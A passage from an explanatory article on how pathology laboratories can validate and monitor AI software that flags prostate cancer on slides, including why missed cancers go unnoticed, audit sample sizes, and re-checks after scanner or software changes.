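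The ratings are also coarse, since a cancer the software fails to flag gets the same overall rating as a map that highlights too much benign tissue. Late output is rated negligible because pathologists can report without the software, but that would no longer be true in a laboratory that had cut staff because software prescreened its slides.

Jia and colleagues illustrate four of the hazards with real patients, including a false flag and a wrongly marked spot, but they have no such example of an unflagged cancer. Perhaps none occurred, though staff are also least likely to notice this hazard.

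### Which errors come to light

Pathologists find false positives in the course of normal work, because somebody looks at every flag. They find an unflagged cancer only if they recognise it without the software's help. Take the earlier example of 300 cancers, of which the software flags 285, and suppose the laboratory compares the software's calls with the final reports:

| | Pathologist reports cancer | Pathologist reports benign |
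|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 276, recorded as correct flags | 9, recorded as false alarms |
| Not flagged | 6, recorded as software misses | 9, not recorded as errors |

The software's sensitivity calculated from the records is 276 out of 282, or 97.9%, but its true sensitivity is 95%. Monitoring therefore has to include a deliberate search for missed cancers.

### Before the first patient

The laboratory should first test the software on its own recent cases, using its own stains and scanner, and compare the results with diagnoses made without the software. Results from elsewhere are only a rough guide. In the FDA's test of Paige Prostate on its own, specificity was 96.7% on slides from the hospital that supplied its training slides and 91.9% on slides from 217 other sites, where blur and pen marks caused some of the false alarms.

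The pass mark needs to be realistic and set in advance, because by the rule of three, a tool that misses none of 100 cancers could still have a true miss rate of 3%.

This is also the time to check that every slide comes back with a result for the right patient. Each of the three Articulate Pro hospitals connected the software differently, one by exporting images daily. Jia and colleagues list the software never running on a slide as a possible failure, and Galen gives no cancer score if too much of the tissue is blurred. In either case, a busy pathologist could assume that the software had checked the slide and flagged nothing.

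### Logging disagreements

Once the tool is in use, the laboratory should record the software's result for each slide, the software version, the scanner, the pathologist's diagnosis and the reason for any disagreement between the software and the pathologist. Jia and colleagues recommend regular audits of such a log. The log is most informative if the pathologist commits to a diagnosis before seeing the output, as in a second read. Paige's software makes this a little easier by hiding its output until the pathologist clicks a button.

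Manual data entry was a burden in Articulate Pro, so a laboratory could automate most of the record and ask for independent diagnoses only in occasional weeks.

The log also gives the share of slides flagged, which can reveal a large fault with almost no extra work but is poor at revealing smaller ones. Tool B flags 399 of 2,000 cores, or 20%. If its sensitivity fell from 99% to 89%, it would flag about 369, or 18.5%. The share can easily vary that much by chance or because the mix of patients has changed.

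### How many unflagged slides to re-read

Re-reading a random sample of unflagged slides is the most direct check for cancers that both the software and the pathologist missed. The reviewers shouldn't know the earlier diagnosis, and the laboratory should mix in some known small cancers. Otherwise the reviewers will expect every slide to be benign, and the laboratory won't know how many cancers they overlook.

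Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether its miss rate has doubled. What matters is the number of lesions in the sample. If it would normally contain nine, it will contain 18 on average after a doubling. The laboratory could investigate whenever reviewers find 15 or more. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time if nothing had changed, and about 80% of the time if the rate had doubled. The sample size is therefore roughly:

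slides to re-read = 9 ÷ usual share of unflagged slides with a lesion

| Usual share with a lesion | Slides to re-read |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 900 |
| 1 in 283 (the 7 in 1,982 from the Ibex study) | about 2,600 |
| 1 in 534 (Tool B, with unflagged cores unread) | about 4,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9,000 |

Re-reading 2,600 slides at half a minute each takes about 22 hours. That is manageable, but a hospital may not have enough slides. One that takes biopsies from 500 men a year, with nine slides each, has 4,500 slides. If 60% are unflagged, it would have to re-read nearly all of those 2,700 to detect a doubling in the rate of missed lesions within a year. An audit of 200 slides would be almost useless for this, because the chance of finding at least one missed lesion would be 51% at the usual rate and 76% at double that rate.

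Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if reviewers find every lesion and the laboratory already knows its usual rate. If reviewers find only 80% of lesions, the sample must be a quarter larger. If the laboratory has to measure its usual rate first, it needs about 5,300 slides before the suspected change and another 5,300 after it. Hospitals using the same product could pool their results, which is a good argument for the national surveillance schemes that Jia and colleagues suggest.

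A laboratory could re-read fewer slides by concentrating on unflagged slides that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the top-scoring tenth of the unflagged slides contained 70% of the missed lesions. About one in 40 of those slides would have a lesion, and re-reading about 370 of them would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. The laboratory would still need to re-read some random slides from the rest, in case the software gave an unusual cancer a very low score. Neither Paige Prostate nor Galen shows a score for an unflagged slide, so the maker would have to supply them.

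### Tracing later cancers back

When a man with an earlier benign biopsy is later diagnosed with cancer, the laboratory can review his old slides and the software's output. This finds overlooked lesions much more efficiently than random sampling, since about one in 12 such men had an overlooked cancer in the study by Wolters and colleagues. It covers only men whose cancer was later diagnosed.

The reviewers should see slides from men who later developed cancer mixed with slides from men who did not, because a reviewer who knows that a man developed cancer will look harder at a doubtful gland.

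This check is slow because missed cancers may take years to appear, and by then the laboratory may have replaced the scanner and the software. The check also can't detect a missed cancer in a man who never has another test or who moves to a different hospital.

### After a new scanner, stain or software version

When a laboratory knows about a change, it can test the effect within days by running the tool before and after on a fixed set of slides that includes many small and unusual cancers. Comparing the tool's results slide by slide is more likely to reveal a difference than comparing two overall percentages. To check a new stain, the laboratory has to cut fresh sections from the same tissue blocks, and these may no longer contain a tiny focus of cancer that was in the original slides.

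When a lab rescans its test slides on a new scanner, the software's results will change for a few of them even if nothing is wrong. The FDA had Ibex test its software on three scanners of the same model. The software flagged one of the 39 positive slides on two scanners but not the third, and it correctly left only 31 of the 38 benign slides unflagged on all three. Scanning the test slides twice on the old scanner would show how much variation is normal.

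Software updates need the same check. Paige locked the version that the FDA authorised in 2021, so it does not change with use, but a new version may miss different cancers. Some makers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that Artera did so to add scanners for its breast cancer software. The entry for Galen in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows no such plan.

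If the software fails the check, a laboratory using Paige Prostate can't lower the threshold, because Paige fixes it for every site. The laboratory would have to stop relying on the software, tell the maker, and re-read the unflagged slides reported since the change. It should begin with the men whose whole biopsy was called benign, because they may have a cancer that nobody is treating or monitoring.
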